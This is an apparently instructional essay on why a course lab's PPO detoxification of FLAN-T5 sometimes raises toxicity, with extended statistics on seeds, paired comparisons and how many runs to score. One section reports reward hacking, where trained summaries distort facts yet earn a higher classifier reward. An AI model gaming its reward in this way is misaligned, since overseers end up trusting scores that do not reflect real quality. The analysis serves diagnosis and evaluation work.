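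A changed default can go unnoticed because it raises no error. Someone who rewrote the lab for the current interface and kept that interface's defaults would train with less random sampling and a KL penalty that starts at a quarter of its old weight. The result might look like a failed rerun, but it would come from different settings. Documentation can also be unreliable about defaults. The old page gives the default learning rate as 0.00001 in one place and 0.0000141 in another, although the notebook sets its own rate.

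The input text can also change without anyone editing the code. Cooper and colleagues found that the standard prompt template for Llama-3.2 inserts the current date. When their tests ran past midnight, the model received different prompts, and up to 37.6% of the outputs differed in a comparison that otherwise showed no differences. They had to fix the date before they could measure the effect of the hardware.

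### What to fix and record

For a rerun that someone else can check, it helps to fix and record:

- the seed at the top of the notebook, the one in PPOConfig, and any set before scoring
- the versions of Python, PyTorch, Transformers, PEFT (the library that handles the adapter) and TRL, including the exact snapshot if TRL came from its code repository
- the type of processor or GPU, the number format, and the batch sizes
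- the sampling settings and maximum lengths, in training and in scoring
- the exact prompts, starting checkpoint and classifier
- whether the notebook ran from top to bottom after a restart

Repeatability is useful for finding faults. If a learner changes one line and every score stays exactly the same, that line probably had no effect. Changing the 42 in the data split would show this.

But a perfectly repeatable run still shows only one of the possible results. If Ryan's notebook had fixed every source of chance, both runs would have printed the same number, which could have been the 19.94% improvement or the 69% worsening. The course could even choose a seed that gives an improvement, and all learners with the same setup would see it, whether or not the recipe works. If training had no effect, scoring noise alone would make about one seed in six show an improvement of 30% or more, so someone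 who tried five seeds would have a 58% chance of finding at least one that did.

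## Causes that push every run the same way

Averaging many runs reduces the effect of scoring noise and training variance, which differ from run to run, but it doesn't reduce a bias that is the same in every run. If a fault in the notebook adds 0.005 to every "after" score, the average "after" score over a thousand learners is still 0.005 too high.

The learners' scores are weak evidence of a shift of this kind. Across the eleven runs with both means on record, toxicity rose by 0.0059 on average, or 19% of the average "before" score. The changes have a standard deviation of 0.0132, so their average has a standard error of 0.0132 ÷ √11, or 0.0040. The t statistic is therefore 0.0059 ÷ 0.0040, or 1.5. If training had no effect on average, a shift at least this large in either direction would occur by chance about one time in six.

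The evidence for a shared shift is weak unless we exclude one run, the 57% improvement in *Week3-Lab3-Detoxification*. Without it, the average rise is 0.0089, the standard deviation falls to 0.0091 and t doubles to 3.1, which would happen by chance only about 1% of the time. But there is no good reason to exclude it. The person who posted it was checking their own notebook to help a worried learner, so it is less likely than most of the others to be on the forum because something went wrong. Several possible causes of a shared shift are still easy to check.

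### Selective posting

People who get a bad result are more likely to post it, and this alone could produce the shift. Suppose that training changes nothing and that the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of 0.0092 from scoring noise. Learners who see a rise then see one of 0.0073 on average, and learners who see a fall see one of the same size. If a rise makes people w times as likely to post as a fall does, the average change on the forum is:

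average posted change = 0.0073 × (w − 1) ÷ (w + 1)

This equals 0.0059 when w is about 9. If the trained checkpoints also differ from each other as much as the learners' scores suggest, the standard deviation rises to 0.0125 and a w of about 4 is enough. With w at 4, four in five posted runs would be worsenings, compared with eleven of the sixteen on record. People are also more likely to post a large worsening than a small one, which would raise the average further. Selective posting could therefore explain the whole shift.

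Someone could test this by deciding in advance to publish every run. If the average rise disappears, selective posting was the cause.

If the rise remains, the code may still not be at fault, because unchanged runs also share the same 160 training dialogues and eleven test dialogues. The training dialogues may happen to teach the model something that raises its score on those eleven. Averaging across learners would not remove that effect, but giving PPOConfig a different seed in each run and scoring on other dialogues would.

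### A penalty that may pull towards the wrong model

The first KL value in Fernando's log is 29.3. It should be zero, because the trainer calculates it before changing any weights, when the model in training and its reference copy should be identical. The KL adds up the differences in log-probability over a summary's tokens, so a value of 29.3 over 40 tokens means that the model in training gives each token about twice the probability that the reference does, on average.

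In a healthy example run from RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, the KL rises as training moves the model away from its reference, then fluctuates. Fernando's KL starts high and fluctuates from there.

A later version of the trainer in Hugging Face's TRL library suggests a reason. If the model being trained has an adapter, the trainer runs that model a second time with the adapter switched off. It then uses this output to calculate the penalty, instead of using the reference model that the notebook supplies. This saves memory because it needs no second copy of the model. PyTorch's *disable_adapter* documentation describes the same technique for another training library.

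Switching off the LoRA adapter to get the penalty's reference model works well when the adapter is new. One of the adapter's two matrices starts at zero, so their product adds nothing, and the model without the adapter is the same as the starting model. But the lab's adapter already holds what the model learned about summarising dialogues in the earlier lab, so switching it off leaves plain FLAN-T5. The penalty would then pull the model towards plain FLAN-T5 and encourage it to unlearn its summarisation training.

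At the first step, the penalty takes 5.9 points off the average reward. Raising every summary's reward from about 1.9 (the reference model's average in Fernando's table) to 3.15 (the reward for the conversation about a contract) would add only about 1.2 points to the average. If the model instead reverted to plain FLAN-T5, the whole penalty would disappear, and the gain would be nearly five times as large.

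If the model is moving towards plain FLAN-T5, the KL should fall. Fernando's first five KL values average 30.3 and the last five 26.4, but they vary so much between batches that chance would produce a trend this strong about 7% of the time. The last value is still 24.0, so the model can't have moved far in ten steps. The notebook's advice that learners look for a falling KL would be bad if the reference is plain FLAN-T5.

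A pull towards plain FLAN-T5 could raise or lower toxicity, depending on which model writes the more toxic summaries. If plain FLAN-T5 often copies lines from the dialogue, moving towards it would put more of the speakers' rude words in the summaries. That would fit Ryan's impression that the trained model repeated offensive words more often. Scoring the model with the adapter switched off would show whether plain FLAN-T5 is more toxic.

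Other explanations for the 29.3 seem less likely. A mistake in preparing the text would affect both models' probabilities equally and cancel out. If dropout were active only in the model in training, it would tend to make that model's tokens less probable and so lower the KL. Still, the lab installs an older snapshot of TRL, which a staff member in *Lab 3 walkthrough* identifies by the code 25fa1bd, and that snapshot may work differently from the later version. A learner can find out in three ways:

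- Search the installed trainer's code for `disable_adapter`, the command that switches the adapter off.
- Before training, calculate the log-probabilities of several summaries under `ppo_model`, under `ref_model`, and under `ppo_model` with its adapter off. If the first two totals agree and the third is lower by about 29 on average, the trainer is comparing the model with plain FLAN-T5.
- Merge the summarisation adapter into FLAN-T5's own weights, then attach a new adapter and train that. Switching off the new adapter gives the starting summariser, so the first KL should be close to zero.

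The third check also repairs the fault, if there is one. Running the repaired notebook several times would show whether the fault affected toxicity.

### Dropout in only one of the two scorings

Programs normally turn dropout on for training and off when the model generates text for a test. PyTorch controls this with a training mode and an evaluation mode, and a model stays in one mode until code switches it to the other.

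The notebook's scoring function doesn't put the model in either training or evaluation mode. In the later version of TRL, the function that creates the reference model puts it in evaluation mode, according to Hugging Face's code. The trainer puts the model being fine-tuned in training mode for every mini-batch and leaves it there at the end of the step.

| Stage | Model | Dropout in the later version |
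|---|---|---|
| "Before" summaries | Reference | Off |
| Summaries in the first training step | Model in training | Depends on how the model was loaded |
| Token probabilities for rewards and updates | Both | Off |
| Summaries in later training steps | Model in training | On |
| "After" summaries | Trained model | On |

If the lab's snapshot behaves the same way, the notebook compares a model without dropout to one with it. Dropout would also affect the summaries PPO learns from, rather than the updates themselves. The text in Fernando's notebook describes loading the trained model back from disk before scoring, which would normally leave it in evaluation mode, but the code instead scores the model already in memory.

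Dropout could raise the average toxicity score even if it pushed the classifier's output up as often as down, because at low scores an increase in the output raises the score more than an equal decrease lowers it. A text whose "hate" output is 3.5 below its "not hate" output scores 0.029. If extra randomness raises the "hate" output by 1 relative to the "not hate" output in half the summaries and lowers it by 1 in the other half, the scores are 0.076 and 0.011. Their average is 0.043, or 48% higher. A change of 0.5 in each direction raises the average by 12%. The reward wouldn't show this effect, because it is the raw output, so equal increases and decreases would cancel.

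Fernando's comparison table of twenty dialogues shows little sign of extra randomness. The trained model wrote its summaries for the table in the same mode as for the "after" score, yet its rewards are no more spread out than the reference model's. However, a modest effect could easily go undetected in only twenty dialogues.

A learner can measure the effect of dropout without any training by scoring the reference model in both training mode (`ref_model.train()`) and evaluation mode (`ref_model.eval()`). The weights are the same, so any difference beyond scoring noise must come from dropout. With 25 summaries of each dialogue in each mode, the test takes about 20 minutes. The scoring noise in the difference would have a standard deviation of about 0.0018, less than a third of the average rise in the learners' runs.

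A learner can check whether the notebook has this problem by printing `ppo_model.training` just before the "after" scoring. If it prints `True`, the model is in training mode, and adding `ppo_model.eval()` before the scoring turns dropout off.

### Dialogues with little toxicity to remove

DialogSum consists largely of polite conversations about things like flights, hats and bank counters. Someone replying in *Lab 3 Qualitative Evaluation of PPO model; wonky results* pointed out that the data aren't toxic, and learners in *Toxicity mean value increased after detoxification* suspected the same. Mild dialogues can't make toxicity rise, but they make the effect of detoxification so small that a minor fault can easily reverse its sign.

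A low average toxicity score doesn't prove that there is nothing to remove. For TRL's detoxification example, Hugging Face gave four untrained models prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and scored their output with the lab's classifier. The averages ranged from 0.008 to 0.020, all below the lab's typical 0.030. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the lab's score includes the dialogue and Hugging Face's left out the prompt. The content of the dialogues is better evidence, and it supports the learners.

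Harmless dialogues also affect what the model learns. In Fernando's table, the summaries of a conversation about buying a toy car have rewards of 1.40 and 1.25, less than half those for the conversation about a contract, although neither conversation contains anything offensive. PPO trains the model to increase reward whether or not a difference in reward reflects toxicity, so the model partly learns to write the kinds of harmless text that the classifier rates highly.

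Testing the same two models on dialogues that contain insults would show whether the data are the problem. If the trained model writes less toxic summaries of those dialogues than the other model, the training works, and the lab's test dialogues contain too little toxicity for it to reduce. If the trained model's summaries are more toxic, the lack of toxic material can't be the explanation.

### Better scores without better summaries

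In reward hacking, a model raises its reward by exploiting a flaw in how the reward is calculated, without getting better at the task. The lab is vulnerable to this because the same classifier provides both the reward and the toxicity score.

One learner, slopez, thought the pair of summaries about Alice's ill mother looked like a form of reward hacking. The trained model's summary earned the higher reward, but in it Alice "doesn't want to visit" Mrs. Brown, when she only said that she couldn't. In *Lab 3 Qualitative Evaluation of PPO model; wonky results*, another learner picked out two suspicious summaries, and the person replying agreed that they looked like reward hacking.

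Fernando's table has similar cases. In one dialogue, two people come home to find a break-in. In the trained model's summary, they open the window themselves and find the television and stereo "borrowed", and the reward is 0.20 higher than for the reference model's summary. In another dialogue, two people complain about a mediocre restaurant. The trained model's summary includes an invented story about the restaurant's new owners, and the reward goes up by 0.58.

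These examples show that the classifier can prefer an inaccurate summary, but not that training taught the model to write one. Each is a single random sample, and learners tend to notice the pairs with the largest rise in reward. Fernando's average reward barely changed, so there is no sign that the model had learned to raise it by any means.

The learner who found the suspicious summaries guessed that the cause was too few epochs (passes through the training data). That is a reason to doubt that reward hacking explains them, since reward hacking usually gets worse with more training.

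Reward hacking is also a poor explanation for a rise in toxicity, because a model that exploits the classifier should get a better toxicity score from it. However, the reward ignores the classifier's "hate" output, so a model could increase its reward without reducing toxicity by learning to write text that raises both outputs. Logging both outputs during training would reveal this.

Reward hacking would be a more serious concern in a longer run. DeepMind (2021) found that most texts that still had high toxicity scores after strong detoxification were false alarms, so training a model to lower the score further would mostly teach it to avoid harmless words and subjects. In the lab, the model could learn to write vaguer summaries that leave out any complaint or argument.

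A learner can check for reward hacking by scoring the summaries with a second toxicity classifier not used in training, and by asking people to judge the summaries' accuracy without knowing which model wrote them. If the first classifier's score improves while the second one's doesn't, or while accuracy falls, the model has probably learned to exploit the first classifier.

### Fine-tuning can make a model less safe

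The remaining possibility is that the trained model really is more toxic. Training meant to reduce toxicity could have this effect because fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety even when the training data are harmless, as it did for Fraser and colleagues' models.

*Fine-Tuning Can Accidentally Make AI More Toxic, Study Finds* describes a similar result for toxicity. The researchers took models whose developers had made them less toxic and undid that work by fine-tuning a small number of weights on non-toxic data. They needed only Google Colab, an online notebook service, and a T4, a modest graphics processor. Toxicity also changed in ways that were hard to predict in models that other people had fine-tuned for purposes such as adding a language. *Why AI Models Get More Toxic After Community Fine-Tuning* reports the effect in models from several companies.

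Those experiments are similar in scale to the lab, but two differences make a real worsening less likely in the lab. Fraser and colleagues started with models that had earlier safety training to lose, whereas the lab starts with a summariser that the course has not yet detoxified. Their training also did not reward safe behaviour, while the lab's reward favours text that the classifier labels as free of hate. PPO could make the lab's model more toxic on average only if something outweighed that reward. The best candidate is the penalty that pulls the model towards plain FLAN-T5, because it is several times as large as the reward.

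To check whether toxicity really worsened, someone could turn dropout off, have both models write many summaries of dialogues that contain insults, and count how often each model repeats or adds an insult. This would test Ryan's observation without relying on the classifier.

Longer training would also help to separate the causes. If the only problem is too little training, more steps should bring toxicity down. If the notebook has a fault, they could make matters worse. A run of 100 steps would take a little over two and a half hours at Fernando's speed, and each cause predicts something different:

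| Cause | What 100 steps should show |
|---|---|
| Too little training | Toxicity falls, and the summaries stay accurate |
| Penalty towards plain FLAN-T5 | The logged KL falls steadily, and the summaries become more like plain FLAN-T5's |
| Dropout in the "after" scoring | Toxicity is higher from the start, but the excess disappears after `ppo_model.eval()` |
| Reward hacking | The lab's classifier gives better scores, but a second classifier or human readers see no improvement |
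| Real loss of safety | The model repeats or adds more insults, even with dropout off |

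## Comparing two saved models

Before looking for a cause, a learner can determine whether the trained checkpoint is more toxic than the one it came from. This requires no further training, so the learner can score both models on as many dialogues as needed and repeat the scoring if a result looks odd.

The starting checkpoint stays in the course's storage, but Fernando's notebook never saves the trained one, so it disappears when the session ends. Adding `ppo_model.save_pretrained("run-1")` after the training loop saves it. The scoring function also has to be changed to return the individual scores in the order of the dialogues, because the mean and standard deviation it returns now aren't enough for a comparison. Both models should be in evaluation mode, so that dropout doesn't affect just one of them.

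### Scoring the starting model against itself

To measure how large a difference chance alone produces, the learner first scores the starting model ten times on the same dialogues, with a different seed each time, and compares the ten means. They form 45 pairs, and any difference within a pair is due to chance. On the lab's eleven dialogues, the typical difference should be near the 30% estimated from the learners' scores, but the ten scorings measure it directly on one machine. If many of the 45 differences are as large as the one between the trained and starting models, the scores are not evidence that training changed anything.

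Measuring how far two models' scores can differ by chance requires training them from different seeds. *When +1% Is Not Enough* (Du, 2025) compared a classifier with an identical copy trained from the same seeds, once on images and once on news stories, and the difference in accuracy was exactly zero both times. This confirms that the code was consistent, but it doesn't measure chance variation, because the two copies shared all their randomness.

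Ten means give only a rough estimate of the noise. Wang recommends calculating the variance of the scores within each question, averaging those variances and dividing by the number of questions. In a simulation with 100 coin-flip questions and five runs, the variance of the estimate from the means was about 500 times as large. The gain would be smaller in the lab, where with eleven dialogues, ten scorings and normally distributed scores, the typical error in the estimated standard deviation would fall from about 24% to 7%. Skewed scores would reduce the benefit further.

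Comparing a model with itself also tests the code. The learner loads the starting checkpoint in place of the trained one and runs the "before" and "after" scorings as usual. Over several repeats, the difference should average close to zero. A persistent gap means the notebook runs the two scorings differently.

### The paired comparison

A paired comparison subtracts one model's score from the other's for each dialogue, then averages the differences. With n dialogues, its standard error is:

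standard error = standard deviation of the differences ÷ √n

Averaging the per-dialogue differences between the models gives the same result as subtracting one overall mean from the other, but it changes the estimate of uncertainty. In Fernando's table, the starting model's summaries get a reward of 3.15 for the conversation about a contract and 0.77 for the one about hats. That gap has little to do with training, but an unpaired analysis counts it as noise. Subtracting within each dialogue cancels whatever that dialogue adds to both models' scores.

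In terms of variances:

variance of the differences = variance before + variance after − 2 × covariance

The covariance is large when both models score high on the same dialogues and low on the same ones. Miller calls the reduction "free" because the models don't have to write anything extra. In Miller's worked example, both models' scores have a variance of 1/12 and a correlation of 0.5. Pairing should then reduce the total variance from 1/6 to 1/12, not to 1/9 as Miller calculates. A later example uses the 1/9, so it should require 727 questions rather than 969.

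Pairing doesn't remove the noise from random sampling, because the two models draw their tokens independently even when they summarise the same dialogue. Averaging several summaries reduces that noise, so the two methods work best together. Wang illustrates this with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. With one answer per problem and no pairing, two typical models have to differ by 11 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant. Either method alone lowers this threshold to 8 points, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

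### Twenty pairs from a published run

The eleven toxicity scores in Fernando's run can't be paired, because the notebook printed only their means and standard deviations. But the later comparison of twenty dialogues lists every reward before and after training. A higher reward means the classifier rated the text as less hateful.

| Dialogue | Before | After | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument about smoking | 0.56 | 1.39 | +0.83 |
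| Mediocre restaurant | 1.88 | 2.46 | +0.58 |
| Buying a hat | 0.77 | 1.30 | +0.53 |
| Flight to London | 1.59 | 1.95 | +0.37 |
| Alice's ill mother | 1.39 | 1.74 | +0.35 |
| Directions to a bakery building | 2.60 | 2.85 | +0.24 |
| Break-in | 2.14 | 2.34 | +0.20 |
| Ordering internet service | 2.34 | 2.45 | +0.10 |
| Contract | 3.15 | 3.14 | −0.01 |
| Medical registration | 1.54 | 1.52 | −0.02 |
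| Shopping online | 2.49 | 2.46 | −0.03 |
| Proofreading a paper | 2.48 | 2.40 | −0.08 |
| Toy car | 1.40 | 1.25 | −0.15 |
| Looking for a job | 2.25 | 2.09 | −0.16 |
| Getting cash | 1.78 | 1.56 | −0.21 |
| Missing luggage | 2.30 | 2.08 | −0.22 |
| Richard's dismissal | 1.55 | 1.27 | −0.28 |
| Volume discount | 2.74 | 2.31 | −0.43 |
| Coffee break | 2.01 | 1.53 | −0.48 |
| Rock band | 2.58 | 1.99 | −0.59 |

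The differences have a mean of +0.027 and a standard deviation of 0.374. The standard error is 0.374 ÷ √20 = 0.084, and the t statistic is 0.027 ÷ 0.084 = 0.32. With twenty pairs, t must be above 2.09 or below −2.09 to be significant at the 5% level. If training had no effect, a mean difference at least this far from zero would occur about three times in four. The 95% confidence interval for the mean difference runs from −0.15 to +0.20.

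The direction of the change isn't clear either. The reward rose for eight dialogues and fell for twelve, and the median difference is −0.02. When the differences are ranked by absolute size, the ranks of the rises add up to 106 and those of the falls to 104.

The mean rose only from 1.98 to 2.00, and the median fell from 2.07 to 2.03. Neither change is statistically significant, although the notebook's commentary calls the difference significant. The commentary also treats the difference as an improvement, which contradicts the 46% worsening.

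Pairing made the comparison much more precise, although the result is still unclear. An unpaired analysis of the same forty rewards gives a standard error of 0.192, more than twice the paired one. Without pairing, each model would have to summarise about 106 dialogues instead of 20 to reach the same precision.

### Why the sorted table misleads

The notebook sorts the table by the change in reward, largest rise first, so all eight rises appear before the first fall. Reward rises by an average of 0.53 in the top five rows, which looks like successful training, but falls by an average of 0.40 in the bottom five.

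Sorting would produce this pattern even if training had done nothing. If twenty differences are drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.374, the five largest average about +0.45. The top of the table is therefore only slightly better than chance would produce.

The smoking argument at the top of the table also makes the mean difference positive. Without it, the mean is −0.016. The rise for that conversation is probably due largely to one unlucky summary from the starting model. At the bottom of the table, the unlucky summary came from the trained model. It has one speaker in the rock-band conversation ask for directions and then hire the other "at a house".

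Selecting the dialogues with the lowest starting rewards causes the same problem. The two lowest, about smoking and hats, also have two of the three largest rises. Extreme values are partly luck, as with the learners' "before" scores. Leaving the rows in dataset order avoids some of this. A learner judging the quality of the summaries can also hide which model wrote each one until afterward.

### A permutation test

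The t statistic relies on the average difference being approximately normal, which is doubtful for a small number of skewed toxicity scores. A permutation test avoids that assumption. It starts from the hypothesis that the two models behave identically, in which case it doesn't matter which one we call "trained". Swapping the labels for one dialogue reverses the sign of its difference, so under this hypothesis each difference is equally likely to be positive or negative.

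1. For each dialogue, average the toxicity scores of the trained model's K summaries, do the same for the starting model, and subtract the second average from the first.
2. Calculate the mean of these differences.
3. Give each difference a random sign, plus or minus with equal chance, and calculate the mean again. Repeat this 10,000 times.
4. Count how many of the random means are at least as far from zero as the real one. Add 1 to the count and divide by 10,001.

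The result is the p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the models are the same. For the twenty pairs above, it is about 0.75, consistent with the t statistic.

The number of differences limits how small the p-value can be. With three differences there are only eight combinations of signs, and at least two are as extreme as the real one, so the p-value can't fall below about 0.25. Du used this test with three training seeds and required a p-value below 0.05 to call a gain significant. Du found no significant gains and presents this as useful caution, but with three seeds no gain could have been significant, however large. With eleven dialogues, the p-value can be as low as 0.001.

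A learner who only wants to compare the models on the lab's eleven dialogues can use a different shuffle, whose result doesn't extend to other dialogues. For each dialogue, the learner pools the 2K summaries from both models, deals them at random into two groups of K, and recalculates the difference between the groups. This compares the observed difference with the variation among summaries of the same dialogue, so having ten or more summaries of each dialogue makes the test sensitive.

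### A bootstrap interval

A p-value doesn't tell a learner how large the change is. The bootstrap gives a range for it by redrawing dialogues from the ones already scored:

1. Average the K summaries and calculate one difference per dialogue, as in the permutation test.
2. Draw n dialogues at random from the n available, allowing repeats, and average their differences.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times and sort the averages.
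4. Take the values 2.5% and 97.5% of the way through the sorted list as the ends of a 95% interval.

Each draw has to use the same dialogues for both models. *Contrastive Decoding for Synthetic Data Generation in Low-Resource Language Modeling* (2025) describes this procedure, using a single list of redrawn examples for all the methods it compares. Using a separate list for each model would bring back the variation between dialogues that pairing removes. Redrawing individual summaries as if each came from a different dialogue would also be a mistake.

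For the twenty rewards, the bootstrap interval runs from about −0.13 to +0.19, slightly narrower than the t-based interval. Wang shows that when there are many questions scored right or wrong, the bootstrap, the direct variance formula and a test that counts wins and losses give nearly the same answer. Miller therefore considers the bootstrap unnecessary in ordinary cases. However, Bowyer and colleagues simulated paired comparisons and found that all the non-Bayesian intervals they tried missed the true difference too often on small tests, so an interval from eleven dialogues is best treated as a lower bound on the uncertainty.

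### Bayesian methods for small tests

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a statement of which values were plausible before the test, and updates it with the results. It can then give the probability that one model is worse than the other, which is closer than a p-value to what a learner wants to know.

The Bayesian methods that Bowyer and colleagues recommend would suit a yes-or-no check, such as whether a model repeats insults from a dialogue. Suppose the starting model repeats an insult in 3 of 20 summaries of a dialogue, and the trained model does so in 7 of 20. With a prior that treats all rates from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the starting model's rate has a Beta(4, 18) distribution and the trained model's has a Beta(8, 14). The first number in each is the count of summaries that repeat an insult plus 1, and the second is the count of other summaries plus 1. If we draw many pairs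 of rates from the two distributions, the trained model's rate is higher in about 92% of them.

The same method can make weak evidence look strong. In Fernando's table, the reward fell for twelve of the twenty dialogues. With a uniform prior, this gives an 81% probability that training lowers the reward more often than it raises it. But twenty tosses of a fair coin give a split at least as uneven as twelve to eight about half the time. The calculation also ignores the size of the changes.

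*Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2025) extends this approach to tests where a model answers each prompt several times. Each prompt gets its own Beta distribution, and combining the distributions gives the uncertainty for the whole test. A learner could use this to estimate the average rate of insults, or the number of dialogues where the rate exceeds 10%. The method can also select the next prompt to repeat, based on which one would reduce the uncertainty most. On two tests of AI agents, this needed 43–44% fewer answers than repeating all prompts equally.

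It would save much less in the lab. On JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, Kher and colleagues found little advantage because the model refused nearly all of them, and the lab's classifier likewise labels nearly every text "not hate". The choice of prior would also matter too much. After ten harmless summaries of a dialogue, a uniform prior still gives a 1/12 chance, about 8%, that the next one is hateful. That figure comes almost entirely from the prior, so these methods need either dialogues with real insults or a prior weighted toward low rates.

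### How many dialogues to score

Calculating the number of dialogues in advance prevents a test that is too small to give an answer. For a paired comparison, Miller's formula is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance of the differences ÷ δ²

Here δ is the change the learner wants to detect. The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a true change of size δ at 80%.

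Suppose the learner wants to detect a 20% change from the starting mean toxicity of 0.0304, so δ is 0.0061. With one summary per dialogue, each model's scores have a standard deviation of about 0.035, as in Fernando's eleven "before" scores. Without pairing, the variance of the difference between two scores is twice the square of that standard deviation, so the comparison needs about 530 dialogues per model. Pairing multiplies that number by 1 minus the correlation between the two models' scores.

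| Correlation between the models' scores | Dialogues needed |
|---|---|
| Unpaired | about 530 for each model |
| 0.63 | about 195 |
| 0.70 | about 160 |
| 0.82 | about 95 |

The earlier variance estimates allow a correlation of at most 0.63 between toxicity scores from single summaries, and the rewards in Fernando's table have a correlation of 0.82. A value of 0.70 is a reasonable compromise. The standard deviation is less certain because it comes from only eleven scores. Even if those scores were normally distributed, the true standard deviation could be half or three times the estimate.

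The test set has 2,005 dialogues, enough for any of these cases. At the speed of Fernando's "before" scoring, 160 dialogues take about six minutes per model. Scoring the whole test set takes about an hour and a quarter per model and could reveal a change of about 6%. The learner should choose dialogues at random rather than take them from the top of the file.

Sample-size calculators can give the wrong number for paired tests. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) describes a shortcut in which the user multiplies a figure based on one model's variance by 1 minus the correlation. This leaves out the other model's variance and gives about half the right sample size. In the paper's example, which compares accuracies of 65% and 60% at a correlation of 0.30, the shortcut gives 515 questions instead of the correct 1,028.

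On 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard, a paired test typically needed fewer than half as many questions as an unpaired one. Kotawala attributes the unpaired formula to Miller, although Miller's section on sample size assumes pairing.

Kotawala also compares the number of questions in a benchmark with the number needed to detect the observed difference 80% of the time. The models gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B differed by 0.46 percentage points on the 10,042 questions of HellaSwag, a sentence-completion benchmark. One version of the significance test gave a p-value of 0.049 and another gave 0.054. HellaSwag had about half the questions needed to detect a gap that small reliably.

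By the same calculation, detecting a rise in reward of 0.027, as in Fernando's table, would take about 1,530 dialogues. Twenty dialogues were too few to show whether such a rise exists.

The learner should also decide beforehand how large a change would matter and when to stop scoring. Checking the p-value after every few dialogues and stopping as soon as it drops below 0.05 raises the false alarm rate far above 5%. With enough summaries, even a trivial change becomes statistically significant. Wang gives the example of two models with true accuracies of 60% and 61%, which enough repeated answers would eventually distinguish with certainty. A detoxified model whose toxicity score is reliably 1% higher than before is worse, but few users would notice.

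### One checkpoint and its recipe

Suppose a learner scores 160 dialogues and the trained checkpoint is clearly more toxic. This is good evidence that the checkpoint is more toxic on similar dialogues, as measured by this classifier. It is much weaker evidence that the training recipe increases toxicity, because testing one checkpoint doesn't measure how much results vary between training runs.

Even two checkpoints trained with the same recipe can differ significantly. Wang compared pairs of models that differed only in their training seed. On a question-answering test, significant differences appeared more often than they would if the seed had no effect, while on HellaSwag they appeared less often.

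Du's protocol deals with this by using one difference per training seed instead of one per question. The lab could do the same by running the training several times with new seeds, scoring every checkpoint on the same dialogues, and treating each checkpoint's average change as a single result.

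## Judging a training recipe from several runs

Whether a recipe tends to raise or lower toxicity depends on the average toxicity of all the checkpoints it could produce, and each run produces only one of them.

A two-level model separates the variation between runs from the noise in scoring each one. For run *j*:

measured change = μ + s_j + e_j

The recipe effect, μ, is the average change in toxicity over all checkpoints the recipe could produce. The seed effect, s_j, is the true difference between run j's checkpoint and that average, and its standard deviation is τ. The last term, e_j, is evaluation noise.

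Based on the learners' scores, τ is somewhere between 0.0039 and 0.0084, and 0.007 is a reasonable working value. That value may be too low, because unchanged reruns all train on the same 160 dialogues, while a new seed in PPOConfig also changes the dialogues.

With R runs and m summaries from each trained model, the uncertainty of the average change is:

variance of the average = (τ² + ω²/m) ÷ R

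Here ω² is the within-prompt variance, 0.00046. The formula assumes that the starting model already has a precise score, which needs to be measured only once.

Scoring more summaries reduces only the second term. One run scored on all 2,005 test dialogues gives a standard deviation of 0.0070, while two runs scored on eleven summaries each give 0.0067. It is also impossible to estimate τ from a single run.

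In *The FID Lottery*, Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) trained an image generator 25 times with different seeds and scored ten sets of images from each model by how much they differed statistically from real images. The scores' standard deviation was 0.438 between training runs and 0.137 between sets of images from the same model. Averaging the scores of ten sets from one model would cut the second figure to about 0.04 and leave the first unchanged.

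They also retrained the model 24 times with every seed fixed, so that only hardware rounding differed. The final weights typically differed by 5–6%, yet the standard deviation between runs fell to 0.047, so rounding mattered far less than the seeds. The lab can use the same method to separate the two levels, but these figures don't apply to its runs, because it starts from a trained adapter and measures something else.

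### Dividing the time between runs and summaries

Each run takes 15.5 minutes to train, and each summary takes about 2.3 seconds. Suppose a learner has five hours for training and scoring, not counting the starting model.

| Runs | Summaries from each trained model | Standard deviation of the average change | As a share of the starting mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7,500 | 0.0070 | 23% |
| 4 | 1,570 | 0.0035 | 11% |
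| 12 | 250 | 0.0021 | 7% |
| 16 | 86 | 0.0018 | 6% |
| 18 | 31 | 0.0019 | 6% |

The best number of summaries per run depends on the two variances and the two costs:

m = √[(ω² ÷ τ²) × (time to train ÷ time per summary)]

This gives about 62. The result stays between roughly 50 and 110 across the range of estimates for τ, so the choice doesn't need to be precise. After about a hundred summaries, time is better spent on another run.

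Those summaries should come from different dialogues. If every run uses the same 86 dialogues, any unusual effect of training on them shifts all the results in the same direction, and more runs won't average it out. If the recipe's effect varies between dialogues with a standard deviation of 0.02, this variation alone would add an error of 0.0022 to the average, more than all the other noise in the 16-run design.

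One solution is to score each run on its own random set of 86 dialogues, so that sixteen runs cover 1,376 of the 2,005 test dialogues. The starting model also has to summarise all of these, which takes about 52 minutes, so that each run's scores can be compared with the starting model's on the same dialogues.

If the runs share the same dialogues, the starting model's toxicity score needs to be based on several summaries of each dialogue. An error in that score shifts every run's change by the same amount, so the spread between runs doesn't reveal it.

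### How many runs to plan

To detect a 20% change, or 0.0061, with 80% probability, the normal approximation gives:

runs = (1.96 + 0.84)² × τ² ÷ δ² = 7.84 × 0.007² ÷ 0.0061² ≈ 10.4

That rounds up to 11 runs, but the calculation assumes τ is known. In practice the learner estimates τ from the same few runs, so the t distribution replaces the normal one, and 1.96 becomes 2.18 for 13 runs. With this correction, 12 runs have a 78% chance of detecting the change and 13 have an 82% chance. Scoring each model on 160 dialogues still leaves some noise, which a fourteenth run offsets. The whole set takes about five hours.

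| Training standard deviation (τ) | Runs to detect 10% | Runs to detect 20% | Runs to detect 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0039 | 15 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.0070 | 44 | 13 | 7 |
| 0.0084 | 62 | about 17 | 9 |

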